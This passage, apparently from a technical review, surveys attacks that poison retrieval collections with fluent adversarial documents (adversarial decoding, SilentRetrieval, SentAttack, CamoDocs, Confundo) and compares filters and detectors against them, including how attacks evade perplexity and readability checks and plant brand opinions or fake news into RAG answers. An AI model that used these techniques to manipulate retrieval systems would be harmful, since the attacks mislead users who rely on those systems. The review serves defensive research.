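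To detect such texts, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B whether each one was meaningless, unintelligible or gibberish. A text got one point for every "no", up to six, and the filter removed texts that scored below a threshold. They tested the filter on one text for each of the ten names and brands used as triggers in the comparison with COLD. With a threshold of one point, the filter caught all ten texts generated by the basic method and removed no genuine documents.

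The same filter did badly against the full method, which had used only Llama's answer to the question about unintelligible text. At the strictest threshold, the filter caught seven of the ten texts but also removed 16% of genuine documents, which would be about 1.4 million passages across all of MS MARCO. The attack therefore carried over to two questions and one judge that it had not used, although the three questions mean nearly the same thing.

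The readability score, rather than the stronger language model, made the texts harder to detect. When Llama proposed the tokens but the search left out the readability score, the filter caught nine of ten texts at the first threshold and all ten at the second, again without removing any genuine documents.

Readability can also be measured much more simply with the Dale-Chall formula, which estimates how hard a text is from its sentence length and share of unfamiliar words. *VerTox* (2026), which trains a language model to write adversarial documents, reports that HotFlip raised the average score by 7.0 points over genuine documents, while VerTox's texts differed from them by only 0.3. The formula can flag broken word pieces, but it cannot check whether the sentences mean anything.

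### Filters against BEAST and adversarial decoding

The later versions compare adversarial decoding with BEAST, a beam-search attack on language models that Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024. Zhang and colleagues adapted BEAST to retrieval. Like adversarial decoding, it builds fluent text from likely tokens, but it has no readability score, so it is close to their basic method.

They also simplified the readability filter to a single request asking GPT-4o to rate a text's readability from 0 to 5. In March 2025 they set this filter and a perplexity filter to catch 80% of each attack's texts, then measured how many genuine documents each filter removed. The conference version instead fixes the thresholds in advance. Its perplexity filter, based on Qwen3-8B, removes texts whose perplexity is above the 99th percentile for genuine documents. Its readability filter removes texts rated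 below 2, a threshold that would also remove 3% of MS MARCO.

| Test | Filter | BEAST | Adversarial decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025: genuine documents removed when the filter catches 80% of adversarial texts | Perplexity | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| | Readability | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| March 2026: adversarial texts caught at a fixed threshold | Perplexity | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| | Readability | 81.8% | 0.0% |

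Both tests support the main finding. BEAST's texts were fluent enough to get past most perplexity filters that a search company could realistically use, but GPT-4o labeled most of them unreadable. Asking a model about readability was useless against adversarial decoding. In the 2025 test it worked even worse than measuring perplexity, because catching most of the adversarial texts meant rejecting nearly two thirds of the genuine ones.

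The exact percentages are less reliable. Those from 2025 are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests a sample of 30 genuine documents. If so, the readability filter's true rate of false alarms against BEAST could be almost 10%, even though it removed none of the 30. The readability scale is also coarse. If GPT-4o answered in whole numbers, the filter had only a few possible thresholds, and moving the threshold by one step could have changed the filter's decision on a large share of genuine documents.

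In the 2026 test, the filter's cut-off happens to be just below the level the attack aims for. GPT-4o gave texts at the capped readability score an average rating of 2.10 in the rating experiment, and the filter accepts anything rated 2 or higher. A slightly stricter filter might therefore catch many more adversarial texts but also reject more genuine documents.

The question put to GPT-4o also matters. The attack asks Llama whether the text is readable, and the filter asks GPT-4o almost the same thing. A defender could instead ask whether a passage seems written to manipulate a search engine or contains instructions for a language model, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such questions. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be better judges.

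Readable text can still be conspicuous. In one printed example about Netflix, six of the 32 words that adversarial decoding added are the brand's name. The sentence is grammatical, but few people would write it, and a detector for repeated keywords might flag it.

### What readability costs in retrieval

The comparison with BEAST also gives an estimate of how much similarity the attacker gives up for readable text. Zhang and colleagues chose ten brands as triggers, including Tesla, eBay and Netflix, and planted three documents for each. Every document began with a fixed message praising or disparaging the brand. They tested 20 MS MARCO queries per brand, and the table shows how often an adversarial document appeared among the top results.

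| Retriever and method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, adversarial decoding | 18.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Contriever, BEAST | 24.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| Contriever, text by GPT-4o that repeats the brand | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| GTE, adversarial decoding | 6.0% | 11.5% | 19.5% | 36.0% |
| GTE-Qwen2, adversarial decoding | 7.0% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 41.0% |
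| GTE-Qwen2, BEAST | 7.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |

On Contriever, readability cost about six percentage points in both the top-1 and top-10 rates. With 200 queries in total, that is about a dozen queries. On GTE-Qwen2, a 1.5-billion-parameter retriever built on a language model, it cost almost nothing. GTE and GTE-Qwen2 were harder to attack than Contriever, by about 11 to 12 percentage points in the top 1 and 20 to 25 in the top 10. (The March 2025 version notes that GTE needed a different clustering of the queries, apparently with five groups instead of three, so its lower rates may come from more planted documents.)

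Asking GPT-4o for a text full of the brand's name is a much weaker attack, so repeating the name alone does not explain the results. However, the four percentages for the GPT-4o attack are identical to those in the first version, which used mostly different triggers and no message. Zhang and colleagues probably carried them over, and if so, the comparison is only rough.

The two later versions also report keeping different numbers of partial texts at each step of the search, 30 in the March 2025 version and ten in the conference version. Their retrieval results are the same, so the amount of computation behind these results is uncertain by a factor of three.

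These conditions favour the attacker because every targeted query contains the brand's name, so a short text about the brand is already close to all of them. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues also tried the much harder task of targeting any query. With 500 documents each, HotFlip reached the top 20 for only about 1% of queries, the basic method for 34%, and adversarial decoding for 12%.

Part of the gap between 34% and 12% arises because the basic method kept 50 partial texts at each step of its search, while adversarial decoding kept only ten. Requiring readable text probably also hurts the attack more here, because no ordinary sentence is about hundreds of loosely related questions at once. Without removing genuine documents, the filter caught at most 60% of the basic method's texts in this test, compared with all of them in the trigger attack, perhaps because the search had no single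 name to repeat.

### Planting opinions and false stories

In the brand experiment, Zhang and colleagues had three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write answers from the first five retrieved results. When those results included an adversarial document, the models repeated its opinion in 66% to 81% of cases if it was negative and 69% to 89% if it was positive. Contriever retrieved such a document in the top five for 46% of queries, so at the highest of these rates, about four queries in ten would get a biased answer. With GTE, fewer than two in ten would.

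The models output these opinions because the fixed message contained instructions to do so, not because the text was persuasive. A filter that looked for instructions might have caught the message, however readable the rest of the document was.

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary disinformation, Zhang and colleagues drew 20 documents from a collection of fake news and had GPT-4o name each one's topic and write 20 queries about it. They used ten of each document's queries to write a suffix for it and the other ten to test the suffix. The table shows how often the document appeared in the results before and after they added the suffix.

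| Retriever | Top 1, before | Top 1, after | Top 10, before | Top 10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.5% | 23.5% | 8.5% | 39.0% |
| GTE | 12.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 12.5% | 31.5% | 18.0% | 48.5% |

Here the newer retrievers were more vulnerable than Contriever. They already ranked some of the false stories high without any suffix, because the stories were about the queries' topics. Adding the suffix raised the top-10 rate by 30.5 percentage points on both Contriever and GTE-Qwen2.

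GPT-4o wrote the queries from only a two-word topic, and real users may ask about a story in more varied ways. MS MARCO may also contain few genuine passages on such topics, which would make the top ten results easier to reach than for a subject in the news.

### How the attack fares in other researchers' tests

Two independent studies found greater drawbacks to making the text readable. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven attacks on Contriever, using 100 Natural Questions queries that the attacker knew in advance. The retrieval score is 1 when planted documents fill the results. When tested alone, adversarial decoding appeared to work as well as any other attack, scoring 0.99 against 1.00 for GASLITE. Rewording the queries did not lower its score.

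The researchers then planted documents from two attacks for the same query. Adversarial decoding supplied 0.03% of the retrieved documents when competing with GASLITE, and 31% when competing with the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, which had done worse than adversarial decoding when each was tested alone. A success rate measures only whether a planted document outscores the genuine ones. These results suggest that unreadable text can outscore genuine documents by a much wider margin than readable text can, and an attacker may need that margin on subjects with strong genuine documents.

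The attack was also less reliable at changing answers than at getting documents retrieved. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's wrong answer to 49% of the questions, although it nearly always received the planted documents. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 87%, so the more capable model was no better at rejecting the false documents.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested a single trigger, "iPhone", on 200 queries from each of three collections. They planted five documents made with adversarial decoding, each containing 50 to 170 optimised tokens, and five made with Phantom, an attack based on HotFlip. Each attack can score at most 1,000 retrievals per collection, which would mean that all five of its documents appeared in the top ten for every query. The table gives retrievals as a share of that maximum, and the last column shows how many of the retrieved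 adversarial-decoding documents a perplexity filter caught.

| Retriever and collection | Phantom retrieved | Adversarial decoding retrieved | Caught by perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms, Natural Questions | 96.4% | 20.3% | 86.7% |
| Contriever-ms, HotpotQA | 93.4% | 21.5% | 66.5% |
| Contriever-ms, MS MARCO | 91.0% | 9.4% | 2.1% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 14.5% | 8.4% | 54.8% |
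| DPR, HotpotQA | 44.7% | 13.3% | 61.7% |
| DPR, MS MARCO | 24.6% | 7.0% | 21.0% |

Phantom's documents appeared four to ten times as often on Contriever-ms, a much larger gap than that between BEAST and adversarial decoding. But Phantom requires the retriever's gradients to produce its documents, which are gibberish, and the perplexity filter caught all of them.

The perplexity filter's detection rate against adversarial decoding varies too widely to support many conclusions. With only five documents for each retriever, the rate depends mostly on which of them the queries happened to retrieve. The results do show that the method doesn't always get past a perplexity filter. A newer detector, which hides the words that contribute most to the similarity score and checks whether a language model can predict them, had a detection rate of at least 96.7% in every case.

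### Poor transfer between retrievers

Readable adversarial documents did not transfer to other retrievers any better than gibberish. In the October 2024 tests, documents generated with adversarial decoding for Contriever reached the top ten for 64.5% of queries on that model, but for only 1.9% on Sentence-T5 and 2.4% on MiniLM. HotFlip, which produces gibberish, had slightly higher rates on those two models. A readable, on-topic document can therefore still rank highly because of features specific to one encoder.

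Zhang and colleagues suggest that a defence could exploit this. For example, a search system could embed each passage with two unrelated retrievers and distrust any passage that ranks high on only one. They warn that more sophisticated attacks might get around such a defence. An attacker who can obtain embeddings from both retrievers could add the second retriever's similarity to the total score, since the search needs neither gradients nor a shared vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues propose optimising against several retrievers at once as future work, but they have not measured how much this would reduce similarity or readability.

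## Fluent documents by rewriting, reconstruction and trained generators, 2025 to 2026

Adversarial decoding writes a passage from left to right and checks its readability as it goes. Other attacks from 2025 and 2026 change a complete text or train a language model to write the whole passage. Their developers measured how natural the results were using perplexity, ratings from a language model, tests of whether one sentence plausibly follows another, and human judgement. A good score is weaker evidence of natural writing if the attack optimised that measure, because the search keeps text that scores well even if it reads badly.

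### Reconstructing text from changed vectors

HotFlip replaces one token at a time, but the retriever compares embeddings of whole documents. The attack in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* changes all of a document's token vectors together and then converts them back into text. The attacker has white-box access but knows no queries, so they take a document that already ranks high and make a useless imitation, which should rank high for the same queries.

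The attack uses two networks. A reconstruction model learns to recover a document's tokens from the vectors that the retriever computes for them. The researchers trained one per retriever on MS MARCO. For SimLM, the retriever in their main tests, it recovered 99.1% of the tokens in Natural Questions passages. A much smaller perturbation model, trained afresh for each document, then changes the vectors. It has two goals: to keep the vectors close to the originals, and to make the reconstruction model produce different tokens. It minimises

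$$L = \mathrm{MSE}\big(\varphi(e_d),\,e_d\big) - \min(L_{\mathrm{CE}},\,5)$$

where $e_d$ stands for the original token vectors, $\varphi(e_d)$ for the changed ones, and MSE for the mean squared difference between them. $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is a cross-entropy, which grows as the reconstruction model gives the original tokens less probability. The cap of 5 stops the search from giving up closeness for ever more different words. If the cross-entropy is an average over tokens, the cap corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, for each original token.

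This loss does not cover the last step, in which the retriever encodes the new text from scratch. The resulting embedding may differ from $\varphi(e_d)$, much as COLD loses similarity when it rounds mixtures to words. That may be why the imitations reached the top ten less often than HotFlip's documents. In the test below, the researchers sampled up to 100 queries per dataset and imitated the top-ranked document for each. The two TREC sets use the MS MARCO collection.

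| Queries | Top 10, HotFlip | Top 10, reconstruction | Perplexity, HotFlip | Perplexity, reconstruction | Seconds per document, HotFlip | Seconds per document, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 68.2% | 43.4% | 6,033 | 189 | 512 | 120 |
| TREC 2020 | 61.7% | 50.0% | 6,391 | 166 | 450 | 116 |
| Natural Questions | 77.3% | 49.0% | 8,022 | 231 | 588 | 128 |
| Quora | 52.7% | 32.0% | 59,469 | 462 | 137 | 97 |
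| FiQA | 58.0% | 37.0% | 6,072 | 159 | 770 | 139 |
| Touché (arguments) | 44.9% | 42.2% | 14,038 | 522 | 231 | 102 |

HotFlip had the higher top-10 rate on all six datasets, but reconstruction had the higher top-50 rate on four. The researchers describe the reconstruction attack as taking under two minutes per document, which is true on four of the six datasets. It was 5.6 times as fast as HotFlip on FiQA but only 1.4 times as fast on Quora, and these times exclude training the reconstruction model.

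The attack did not optimise perplexity, so the low values are independent evidence that the text is more predictable than HotFlip's. The researchers attribute this to the reconstruction model, which predicts each token from a vector that also carries information about its context. The text is still nonsensical, which they acknowledge and accept because their attacker only wants to fill the results with useless documents. Three experts judged whether 30 of these documents answered the query or repeated the original's information, but nobody rated their fluency.

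The researchers also report that the imitations transfer to other retrievers better than HotFlip's documents on most datasets. However, their measure of transfer counts an attack as successful if the planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. On TREC 2019, where a query has 95 relevant documents on average, adding random noise to the vectors succeeded 73.5% of the time by this measure, but the resulting documents reached the top ten for only 2.3% of queries.

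### Several replacements within a perplexity budget

Replacing one token at a time seldom leads from one fluent sentence to another. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, addresses this by changing three tokens together. The attacker has white-box access and plants one document for each known query. The search starts from the passage that the retriever ranks first for the query, so the text is already fluent and on topic. It looks for the document $d$ that maximises

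$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(d)\big) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{PPL}(d)-\tau\big)$$

where PPL is perplexity under GPT-2, $\tau$ is the budget and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Qian set the budget to 50, close to the 95th percentile for genuine Natural Questions passages, and the weight to 0.1. A text with a perplexity of 45 pays no penalty, while one with a perplexity of 55 loses 0.5, more than a few token changes are likely to gain in cosine similarity. The search also rejects any text over the budget, so the limit is effectively a hard one.

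At each step, the attack uses gradients to pick the three most influential positions and ten candidate tokens for each. A beam search then tries combinations of these candidates and scores the resulting texts. These scores are exact, but the perplexity signal used to propose candidates is only approximate because the retriever and GPT-2 split text into tokens differently. After the search, a language model writes a sentence that states the attacker's false answer in the style of the passage, and the attacker appends it.

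On a 361,000-passage version of Natural Questions, the documents reached Contriever's top ten results for 84.6% of queries. Their average perplexity was 32.4, compared with 28.4 for genuine passages. The success rate was 79.8% when tokens were replaced one at a time under the same budget, so changing several together helped somewhat. Tightening the budget to 30 lowered the rate to 76.3%, and loosening it to 80 raised it to 87.9%.

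Qian's version of GASLITE reached 76.8% with a perplexity of 38.6. Ben-Tov and Sharif's original attack had ranked first for every known query without a fluency limit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how GASLITE performs at full strength.

Some of Qian's figures are hard to reconcile. The search starts from the top-ranked passage and tries to raise its similarity further, yet only 84.6% of the results rank in the top ten. That rate is exactly the same with the tailored false sentence, a stock sentence or no added sentence, although these texts should have different embeddings. Qian suggests that the token changes prepare the passage so that the added sentence does not lower its rank, but the search objective does not include that sentence.

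The attack became less successful as the collection grew. Each of the 3,452 queries had its own planted document. Qian used a sample of 1,500 queries for the results in the last three rows.

| Passages in the collection | Planted share | Top-10 success |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% |
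| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% |

The attack lost only 12 percentage points when the collection was 210 times as large. One likely reason is that the 361,000-passage collection already included the relevant passages and many close competitors, and the larger ones added Wikipedia passages mostly about other subjects.

Re-ranking had a similar effect. Qian tested a small re-ranker with 22 million parameters, both alone and combined with BM25, and then tested an adaptive attack that added the re-ranker's score to its objective.

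| Search system | Standard attack, top 10 | Adaptive attack, top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.6% | n/a |
| Contriever and re-ranker | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Contriever and BM25 | 79.2% | n/a |
| Contriever, BM25 and re-ranker | 67.3% | 71.6% |

The adaptive attack recovered about half of the drop caused by the re-ranker, but took 42 minutes per document instead of 15. Against a re-ranker with 220 million parameters, the standard attack reached 68.4%, and Qian did not try an adaptive attack. Re-rankers had stopped most of MCARA's documents and StealthRank's product descriptions. Qian's documents probably get past re-rankers more often because each starts as a passage relevant to the query.

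This attack optimised perplexity, so the human study is better evidence of how natural the text is. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 600 documents, 150 of each kind, without knowing whether the claims were true. They rated fluency, coherence and suspiciousness from 1 to 5, and Qian counted a document as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was at least 4. PoisonedRAG is an earlier attack that adds text to a false passage to raise its rank.

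| Documents | Fluency | Coherence | Suspiciousness | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.52 | 4.41 | 1.42 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 3.84 | 1.94 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.58 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' 2023 attack | 1.87 | 2.14 | 4.24 | 83.3% |

The annotators flagged 22 of Qian's documents and 11 genuine ones. If people could not tell the two kinds apart, a gap this large would still appear in about 6% of such studies, so the result is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% threshold. People noticed Qian's text far less often than gibberish, but the study does not show whether that text reads better than other fluent attacks, because it left out GASLITE, the only other attack in Qian's comparison with similarly low perplexity.

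Automatic checks that the attack was not optimised to pass also caught more documents. A separate perplexity check with the same limit of 50 caught 8.7% and GPT-4 caught 14.2%, while two detectors based on other signals caught 31.6% and 34.2%. Qian gives no false positive rates for them.

### Attaching a genuine passage

Synonym attacks such as MCARA work poorly on documents that start with a low rank, because changing a few words cannot make an unrelated page relevant. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a whole genuine passage to the document before replacing any words. The attacker has black-box access and sees only the top ten results for each query.

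The attacker submits the target query, then each returned document as a new query, repeating this to collect several hundred documents. They train a surrogate retriever on results like these, cluster the collected documents by their embeddings and take a central document from each of five clusters. Attaching one of these documents to the target moves the combined embedding towards that of the attached document. Wei and colleagues assume that the embedding of a joined text is roughly the average of its parts' embeddings, weighted by length. If the target scores 0.3 for the query and an attached passage of equal length scores 0.8, the joined text would score about 0.55.

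The attack then replaces important words with synonyms to lower

$$0.4\,\lVert E(d)-c\rVert^2 + 0.6\,\big(1-\cos(E(d),\,E(q))\big)$$

where $c$ is the embedding of the attached passage. The first term is meant to keep the joined document coherent, but it compares only embeddings and does not check whether the sentences fit together.

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on coCondenser with 300 queries. The table gives the share of MS MARCO documents that reached the top ten.

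| Starting rank | MCARA | Attached passage only | Synonyms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 200 | 43.5% | 27.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 201 to 1,000 | 28.1% | 15.8% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
| Below 1,000 | 24.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 34.9% |
| Random mix of all three | 32.0% | 15.8% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

The two steps work much better together than alone, especially on documents that start low in the ranking. However, the size of the gain is in doubt because of the results on the mixed set, in the last row. For the other three methods, the mixed-set rate is within about two points of the average of the rows above it. For the full attack, that average is 47.4%, but the mixed-set rate is only 36.1%, four points higher than MCARA's. Wei and colleagues do not explain why the full attack's mixed-set rate is so far below its average.

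A stricter limit on synonyms weakened the attack sharply, as Morris and colleagues had found for classifiers. Wei and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.8 between a word and its replacement. Raising the minimum to 0.9 cut the share of passages that reached the top 1,000 from 64.7% to 38.4%.

Wei and colleagues measured naturalness in four ways after the attack had finished, and optimised none of them. In a sample of 32 documents, GPT-4o-mini gave an average fluency rating of 3.77 out of 5, perplexity was 61.3, and two grammar checkers found 127 errors. The figures for MCARA were 3.81, 58.1 and 138. The MCARA rating and perplexity are identical to those Liu and colleagues published in 2023, when five people did the rating. If Wei and colleagues reused those figures, they compared a language model's rating with human ratings.

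The fourth measure was next-sentence prediction, a task on which BERT learned to tell a sentence's real continuation from a random one. The joined documents in the mixed set scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for natural text. The high score is weak evidence of coherence, because the model may simply be poor at judging such joins. In one of the paper's own examples, the query asks about the president of a community college, but the attached passages are mostly unrelated dictionary-style entries, including explanations of the verb "linger".

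### Filtering replacements by perplexity

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces tokens to spread the embeddings of its planted documents apart, in order to evade defences that look for groups of retrieved documents with suspiciously similar embeddings. For each query, a language model writes truthful passages about the topic and passages that support a false answer. The attack cuts both into pieces, replaces tokens in the truthful pieces only, and joins each truthful piece to a false one.

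The attack cannot spread the documents without limit. If $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are their embeddings, $c$ is the centre of these embeddings and $q$ is the query's embedding, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j-q\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j-c\rVert^2 + \lVert c-q\rVert^2$$

The documents' average squared distance from the query is therefore at least as large as their spread. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is two minus twice their cosine, so a spread of 0.4 limits the documents' average cosine with the query to at most 0.8.

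Jung and colleagues choose replacement tokens with HotFlip's gradient estimate and add a coherence filter. For each position, the attack uses the gradient to select 1,000 candidate tokens, keeps the 100 that give the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, and picks the one that spreads the documents most. On HotpotQA, the filter lowered average perplexity from 738.6 to 401.3.

In one printed example, from a passage about a compilation album, the filter removes fused word pieces and restores some grammar, but the sentence is still meaningless. The unfiltered version contains "aEnhancedmentionedKnowing musician", while the filtered version has "a well-affected musician who has had outstanding instrumental role on Snapchat County scene". Another filtered document opens with a run of repeated words such as "Transformers" and "Wonderland". The same kind of repetition had lowered perplexity in Song and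 colleagues' 2020 tests.

Even with the filter, the full method's text had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 397.9, compared with 308.9 when Jung and colleagues replaced the same number of tokens at random without a filter. Selecting tokens by gradient evidently tends to produce unusual ones, and the filter only partly corrects for this.

The improvement is in GPT-2 perplexity, which the attack was built to lower and which is the only measure of readability they report. They found that a perplexity filter did not stop the attack, but they set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine retrieved document, about 20,500. This threshold is roughly 50 times the average perplexity of the filtered documents and 28 times that of the unfiltered ones, so the filter could hardly have caught either.

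### Training a generator with a perplexity reward

All the attacks above run a new search for each document. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the whole passage. The trained model can then produce text for a new question without a search.

Hu and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several passages for a question, each passage receives a reward, and training makes high-scoring passages more likely. The reward is the sum of scores for similarity to the question, whether a second language model gives the attacker's answer after reading the passage, how well the passage does on both when the question is reworded, and fluency. The fluency score is negative perplexity. The similarity score combines word overlap, as in BM25, with the average cosine similarity under three embedding models.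 Because search systems often cut documents into chunks, they also split passages at random points during training and reward the better part.

They then removed parts of the reward one at a time. The table shows how often the target system retrieved the passage in its top three results for questions about Harry Potter.

| Training | Retrieved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 100% | 13.1 |
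| Without the fluency and length part | 93% | 64.1 |
| Without the similarity part | 66% | 46.1 |
| Without the part for the attacker's answer | 5% | 8.7 |

Fluency did not reduce retrieval here. For a single known question, a short, plain answer is both easy to predict and close to the question, so fluency and retrieval conflict much less than when one passage must match thousands of queries. The passages also did well on retrievers outside the training set, including BM25, on which the gibberish passages of 2023 had failed completely. The word-overlap reward probably explains much of the success on BM25.

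Genuine text in the same dataset had a perplexity of 23.4, so the generated passages were more predictable than human writing, which is a reason to doubt their quality. The paper's example consists of three short sentences that all make the same claim, and the first lacks a verb. Repetition lowers perplexity, so a model rewarded for low perplexity can learn to repeat itself. A defender could treat unusually low perplexity as a warning sign. Hu and colleagues report no other measure of naturalness.

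### What the measures of naturalness can show

The table lists how each attack controlled its text separately from what its developers measured afterwards. The perplexity figures come from different language models and collections, so they cannot be compared across rows.

| Attack | Control on naturalness during the attack | Results on measures it optimised | Results on other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
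| Reconstruction | None | n/a | Perplexity 159 to 522 |
| SilentRetrieval | GPT-2 perplexity of at most 50 | 32.4 (genuine 28.4) | People flagged 14.7% (genuine 7.3%) |
| SentAttack | Minimum similarity between synonyms | n/a | Model's rating 3.77 of 5; perplexity 61.3; next-sentence score 0.81 (natural 0.82) |
| CamoDocs | Choice of tokens by GPT-2 perplexity | 401.3 (738.6 without the filter) | None |
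| Confundo | Perplexity reward | 13.1 (genuine 23.4) | None |

Measuring perplexity with a different language model is only a partial check. Qian also scored documents with Llama-2, which gave perplexities of 26.1 for the attack and 22.7 for genuine text. But the Llama-2 scores correlated with GPT-2's ($\rho = 0.84$), and 91.3% of a sample that passed the GPT-2 limit also passed a Llama-2 limit. When two models' scores are this similar, nonsense that passes one limit will tend to pass the other. A rating of the text's meaning, by a person or by a model the attack did not use, tests something perplexity does not measure. Only SilentRetrieval reports human fluency ratings alongside ratings of genuine text.

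### Where token substitution ends

A false passage can rank high without technical manipulation, as some unaltered fake news stories did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. An attack goes beyond such ordinary deceptive writing when the attacker uses the retriever's scores or gradients to help choose the words. In token substitution, the attacker does this by replacing tokens in an existing text.

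By this standard, SilentRetrieval combines token substitution with ordinary writing, since a language model wrote its false sentence. When Qian added that sentence to the original passage without replacing any tokens, the document reached the top ten for 38.2% of queries, compared with 84.6% for the full attack. More than half of the attack's success therefore depended on substitution. SentAttack similarly combines substitution with human-written text, though neither part has to contain a falsehood.

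Confundo is closer to deceptive writing than to token substitution, because it replaces no tokens and the retrievers influence it only through training. Without the similarity reward, the system still retrieved 66% of Confundo's passages, since a direct answer to a question naturally resembles the question.

CamoDocs replaces tokens only in the truthful half of the document and leaves the false half as a language model wrote it. A filter that looked for odd wording could catch the document because of its truthful half, but an editor who repaired the strange words would leave the false claim in place.

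## Detecting adversarial documents that read well, 2025 to 2026

Filters that look for unnatural text caught the gibberish passages of 2023 almost perfectly. By 2025, attackers could use a language model to write the whole document, leaving these filters little to detect. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that examine how a document gets its similarity score, or which queries retrieve it, instead of how well it reads.

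### Perplexity filters against fluent text

Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. For a perplexity filter, the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two genuine texts have perplexities of 60 and 150, and two adversarial texts have 50 and 80. The adversarial text has the higher perplexity in only one of the four pairs, so the area is 0.25. A value below 0.5 means the adversarial texts are generally more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that removes the least fluent text would tend to remove genuine documents first.

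Some recent attacks appear to have reached this point. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to paraphrase an irrelevant document so that a retriever would rank it high for a chosen query. Their attack, AdvRAGgen, penalises the model for simply copying the query. The system retrieved at least one of the planted documents for 70% to 95% of queries, depending on the retriever and collection. Their average perplexity under GPT-2 was 74 on Natural Questions and 53 on FiQA, compared with 143 for unaltered documents. (The paper gives the same figure of 143 for both collections.)

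*ADMIT* is an attack on systems that check claims against retrieved evidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a passage that contradicts the evidence, test it on a stand-in fact checker, and rewrite it until the verdict changes. The attack changed the verdict for 86% of claims on average, although the passages planted for each claim made up about a millionth of the collection. Neither perplexity nor ROUGE-N, a measure of word overlap between texts, could separate these passages from genuine ones. A classifier trained to detect fake news labelled nearly all the planted passages as real.

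Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, report that perplexity-based detection also failed against an attack that makes a RAG system give fluent but useless answers. They call such an answer a soft failure, because the system discusses the question without committing to an answer. The attack plants one document per query, which a language model repeatedly rewrites to make it more effective. The researchers set no limit on perplexity, since text from a language model is already fluent, and the documents still evaded detection.

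ADMIT and the soft-failure attack use neither the retriever's scores nor its gradients, so they are closer to deceptive writing than to token substitution. However, adaptive attacks that optimise similarity have also evaded perplexity filters.

### Seven defences in one benchmark

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 13 attacks against seven defences. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions for four of the attacks. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG adds the query to its false passages, while the white-box version adds tokens chosen by gradient. The AGGD attack uses the search method of the same name. CorruptRAG plants a single passage per query, containing the claim that other sources are out of date.

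| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Vector-length filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 61% | 31% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 63% | 64% | 28% | 6% |
| AGGD | 51% | 50% | 50% | 23% | 4% |
| CorruptRAG | 88% | 89% | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The perplexity and vector-length filters made almost no difference, even against the two attacks that choose tokens by gradient. The benchmark's retriever uses cosine similarity, so attackers gain nothing from long vectors, which probably explains why the length filter failed. The perplexity result is more surprising, because Kim and colleagues set a GPT-2 perplexity limit of 200 and removed at least 99.6% of the white-box PoisonedRAG documents that their retrievers had returned, with little effect on ordinary searches. The two teams may have used very different thresholds.

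TrustRAG did best, holding all 13 attacks to a success rate of 6% or less on Natural Questions. It discards retrieved documents that form a tight cluster, then has the language model compare the rest with knowledge from its training. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and keeps the keywords that recur across the answers. Both defenses depend partly on the language model, and both can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. In tests by Kim and colleagues with Llama-2-7B and DPR, TrustRAG lowered the share of correct answers on an unpoisoned collection from 59.5% to 36.0%. CamoDocs also targets the kind of clustering TrustRAG uses.

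### GMTP: can a language model predict the important words?

Because average perplexity can hide a few strange tokens, GMTP, the detector that Kim and colleagues designed, examines only the tokens that contribute most to the similarity score. For each retrieved document $d$ and query $q$, it computes

$$g_t = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_t}\, s(q,d) \right\rVert$$

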